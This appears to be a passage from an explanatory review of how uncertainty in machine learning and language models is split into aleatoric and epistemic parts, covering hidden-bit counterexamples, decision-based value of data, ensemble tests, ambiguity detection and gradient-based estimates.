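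In the second case, more data would not improve the line, so some researchers count the error of 0.089 as aleatoric even though nothing about the curve is random. Others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that this choice matters in practice, since someone who labels the error aleatoric may stop looking for a better model.

### When more of the same data never helps

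*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two of these definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One defines it as mutual information, and the other as the uncertainty that more training data would remove.

The proof uses a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training examples have input 0, and their labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the bit. The task is to predict the label at input 1, which always equals the bit.

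Without knowing the bit, the best prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew the bit would have no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats and the aleatoric part is zero. However, more training examples would only add coin tosses at input 0, and even a million of them would leave the uncertainty at 0.693 nats. By the second definition, then, none of it is epistemic, although a single label from input 1 would remove it.

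Young divides uncertainty into three parts: noise, uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. For example, a company with sales records only from a city could collect many more of them and still not learn how a local irrigation rule affects farm prices.

The strict contradiction arises only if the training data never include the input in question. If even a small share of the examples come from that input, enough data will eventually remove the uncertainty, but this can take many examples. Suppose the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit only 90% of the time, which lowers the mutual information to 0.368 nats. If one training example in 1,000 comes from input 1, then by Young's formula at least 0.092 nats remain after 780 examples. If we instead collect labels at input 1, one label lowers the mutual information to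 0.146 nats on average, and two lower it to 0.083.

Data can also increase the mutual information. Suppose the label and the hidden bit are independent coin tosses, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing the bit would not help predict the label, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the label are aleatoric. After the report, the bit would determine the label, so all 0.693 are epistemic. The best prediction is still 0.5, but learning the bit would now improve it. Recording the view has a similar effect on a network that hasn't yet learned how much a view is worth.

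The spread of an ensemble can miss this kind of uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the version with 90% agreement. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Each network had learned that the best prediction was 0.5, which removed the disagreement that was supposed to indicate the uncertainty.

A second result covers linear models with more weights than training examples. In these models, the spread of the predictions at an input outside the data depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling the standard deviation of those weights quadruples the variance of the predictions, although the information in the data stays the same. Most deep ensembles fall somewhere between these two extremes, so neither result gives a correction for them.

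### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose starting from the decision that the prediction is for. The user specifies a loss for each combination of action and outcome. The uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that the user can expect, given the model's current beliefs. The value of new data is

uncertainty now − average uncertainty after m new examples

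This value depends on the loss, the learning method and how the new examples are collected, so it handles Young's hidden bit correctly. Under log loss, more examples at input 0 have a value of zero, while one example at input 1 has a value of 0.693.

Suppose we predict a house's price from the average price of four similar houses, using squared error, and the noise variance is 4. The total variance is 5, with 4 from noise and 1 from estimating the average with only four houses. Four more houses would lower the total by 0.5, to 4.5, and another four would lower it by only 0.17, to 4.33. Even unlimited data could not lower it below 4, the noise variance.

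The loss matters because some uncertainty has no effect on the decision. Suppose a bank will lend 5 against the house if the chance that it sells for less is below 5%. With a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, that chance is 1.3%. Removing all the model variance would lower it to 0.6%. The bank would lend in either case, so more precise data would be worth very little for this decision.

Nobody knows what the new data will contain, so the model has to simulate them. If the model is wrong, so is the estimate of the data's value. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information is one such estimate. In simulations with simple models and little data, it was a poor estimate of how much the entropy would eventually fall, but a better one of how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters.

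This may explain why mutual information is useful for choosing which examples to label. In their comparison, it led to better choices than total entropy, even though total entropy was closer to the eventual reduction in uncertainty. People usually collect labels a few at a time, so the value of the next label matters more than the effect of infinite data. The researchers therefore recommend estimating the value of a realistic amount of data and paying less attention to the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty.

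They would also replace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Kirchhof and colleagues would keep them, despite their own criticism, because the words are widely used and quickly convey the general purpose of a method. About one new preprint a day mentioned them in 2024. Kirchhof and colleagues ask authors who use the words to define them and say what the estimate is for. They also cite a 2009 argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the labels only show colleagues which uncertainties someone plans to reduce.

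The disagreement has little practical effect if each label names the action that would reduce the uncertainty. If uncertainty about a farm's value is labelled only "epistemic", readers can't tell whether more city sales would reduce it, so a more useful label is "the part that 10,000 more city sales would remove".

### Testing the labels on molecules

Tolloso and colleagues tested whether one of a deep ensemble's two variance terms is irreducible and the other reducible. Their computed energies contain no random noise, so in principle more data would remove the model variance and a better model would remove the bias, leaving no error.

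The uncertainty term usually called aleatoric shrank along with the training residuals. Tolloso and colleagues conclude that it acts more like a reducible estimate of how hard the training examples are to fit than like irreducible noise.

They also used each term to choose new training data. From 2,500 high-energy arrangements of atoms, they selected the 500 with the highest learned variance, the highest spread or the highest total. All three selections did better than a random one. This suggests that the learned variance did not measure only noise, because pure noise should be a poor guide to where more data would help.

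For ensembles first trained on less accurate energies that take less computation, the three methods lowered the error by 2.3 to 2.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom more than random selection did, with a starting error of about 59. For ensembles trained only on accurate energies, the advantage was 0.8 to 1.6, with a starting error of about 75. The gains were small, and in the first group the choice of term made almost no difference.

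This test favours the learned variance because the targets had no real noise. With noisy targets, selecting by the learned variance could choose inputs where more data would help little. The experiment also covered only one round of selection. It shows that the learned variance can include a lot of reducible error, but not that it is safe to use for choosing data in general.

### What to vary in a language model

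Retraining a large language model on many bootstrap replicates takes too much compute, so researchers usually vary something that requires less compute and measure how much the answers differ. The table lists the main options.

| What varies | What the variation measures | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random samples of the answer | The total spread of one model's answers | The spread alone doesn't show this |
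| The wording or template of the prompt | Sensitivity to wording | A better template |
| The worked examples in the prompt | Dependence on the choice of examples | Better examples |
| Clarifications of the question | Ambiguity that affects the model's answers | Asking the user |
| Copies fine-tuned on different data or seeds | Variation from fine-tuning | More fine-tuning data, or averaging the copies |

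Repeated samples are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret, because they reflect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. They can also miss errors entirely. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer looks certain. Bias in an ensemble causes the same problem. Fine-tuned copies have a similar weakness because they share the pretrained model and any errors it contains.

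Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe these methods with one formula. For any kind of added context C, such as a clarification or an example, the uncertainty that C could remove is

entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer given C

Whether an uncertainty can be reduced then depends on which contexts are available. The reducible part has the same form as the mutual information of an ensemble, with contexts in place of networks.

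### Why a clarifying question can remove apparent noise

Suppose a user asks when *The Office* ended. The British version ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013. A model that knows both dates but not which version the user means might give each answer half the time, which is an entropy of 0.693 nats. Training it on more television history would not help. If the model asked "British or American?", the user's reply would supply the missing input variable and reduce the entropy to zero.

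Researchers disagree about what to call this uncertainty. Hou and colleagues, who measured it with the formula above in 2024, called it aleatoric because it comes from the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call it epistemic because a clarification removes it. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that both names can be defended. No model could know from the conversation so far which version the user means, but a chatbot that can ask a question can find out.

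*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in measuring ambiguity through a model's answers. If the model has only heard of the American series, it will answer 2013 to both clarified questions, and the formula will give zero even though the original question is ambiguous. Conversely, if the model gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, the formula will indicate ambiguity where there is none. In both cases, the model's ignorance or instability distorts the estimate of the question's ambiguity.

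Nahum and colleagues therefore measure ambiguity without using answers. They ask a model to list possible clarifications, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If six of ten clarifications refer to the American series and four to the British one, the entropy is 0.673 nats. On three benchmarks covering general questions, questions about images, and database queries, their best method detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also generated between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text.

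The improvement in accuracy is small, and both scores are much closer to guessing than to perfect detection. Both approaches also depend on the model to generate the clarifications. A model trained on text that never mentions the British series might not suggest it, and would then miss the ambiguity whether or not it went on to answer.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have several right answers however clearly the user asks them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) study such questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*. One of their questions asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, and the valid answers are heat, fuel and oxygen. They estimate how often each answer should occur from how often it appears with the question's subject in a body of text. The estimated shares are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

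They define the true epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities. If a question has only one right answer, the divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely must then give the right answer a low probability, so high entropy reliably indicates a large error. Low entropy usually indicates a small error, as long as the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

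When a question has several right answers, this link no longer holds, and ranking models by entropy can put them in the wrong order. A model that gives exactly the right shares for the fire triangle has an entropy of 1.09 nats and an error of zero. A model that gives heat a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each has a lower entropy, 0.11 nats, but an error of 1.91.

Mutual information has the same problem. If three models each assign all their probability to a different component, their mutual information is 1.10, the highest possible for three components. Yet their average gives each component a probability of one third, which is almost exactly right, with an error of 0.004.

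Tomov and colleagues tested entropy-based methods, ensembles and methods that read a model's internal activity on two sets of such questions. All did little better than chance at identifying large errors. However, by their strict definition of error, a model that always answers "heat" has a large error even though it gives a correct answer every time. The result matters most when users need the probabilities themselves, as when a doctor wants to know how often each treatment is appropriate.

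Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use a more practical test that accepts any valid answer. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one has several and one is too vague to answer. When the model is uncertain about a question with a single right answer, it should look up the fact or abstain. If several answers are right, it can give any of them. If the question is vague, it should ask what the user means.

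One study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models from 2024 and 2025. On its scale, 1 means a measure identified the wrong responses perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance. The table shows three of the measures. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, and semantic density combines the meanings of the answers with their probabilities.

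| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse when there were several right answers or when some questions were vague, but they remained well above chance. The usual measures are therefore still useful for deciding which answers to check, though less useful than tests with one right answer per question suggest. A single score cannot show which of the three responses is appropriate.

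### Estimating both parts from gradients

The gradient method of Grünefeld and colleagues estimates noise and model uncertainty separately, using only one model. Its estimate of model (epistemic) uncertainty is the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the model's parameters. For longer answers, the method averages the probabilities of the words or word fragments. The calculation takes one backward pass through the model and was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

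They tested it on four language models, using TriviaQA, which contains factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
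| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, the epistemic estimate alone is close to chance, while the epistemic and aleatoric estimates combined score 0.61. The paper's abstract describes the combined estimate as near chance on TriviaQA, which does not match this result. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be equally confident in right and wrong facts, and that the gradient is more informative when plausible answers compete. Most of the combined score comes from the aleatoric estimate, which needs no gradient. Adding the epistemic estimate raised the score on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.63, but the improvement on TriviaQA was not statistically significant.

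The two estimates also cannot show which source of uncertainty is larger. The method assumes that every parameter is equally uncertain, but the variance is unknown, so it is set to 1. If the true variance were 0.01, the epistemic estimate would be 100 times too large. The ratio of the two estimates is therefore meaningless, although the epistemic estimate alone can still be used to rank one model's answers. The unknown variance also differs between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the estimates from three models and used it to spot wrong answers from the fourth, it did no better than chance.

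Trying a quick version of each action may be a more informative way to choose between them. Suppose a model's answers to a question have an entropy of 0.69 nats. If adding a relevant document lowers this to 0.10 and adding clarifications leaves it unchanged, looking up the facts is more promising than asking the user. Lower entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model may repeat an error in the document. Checking a sample of the new answers against known facts would show whether the document had made the model more accurate as well as more consistent.
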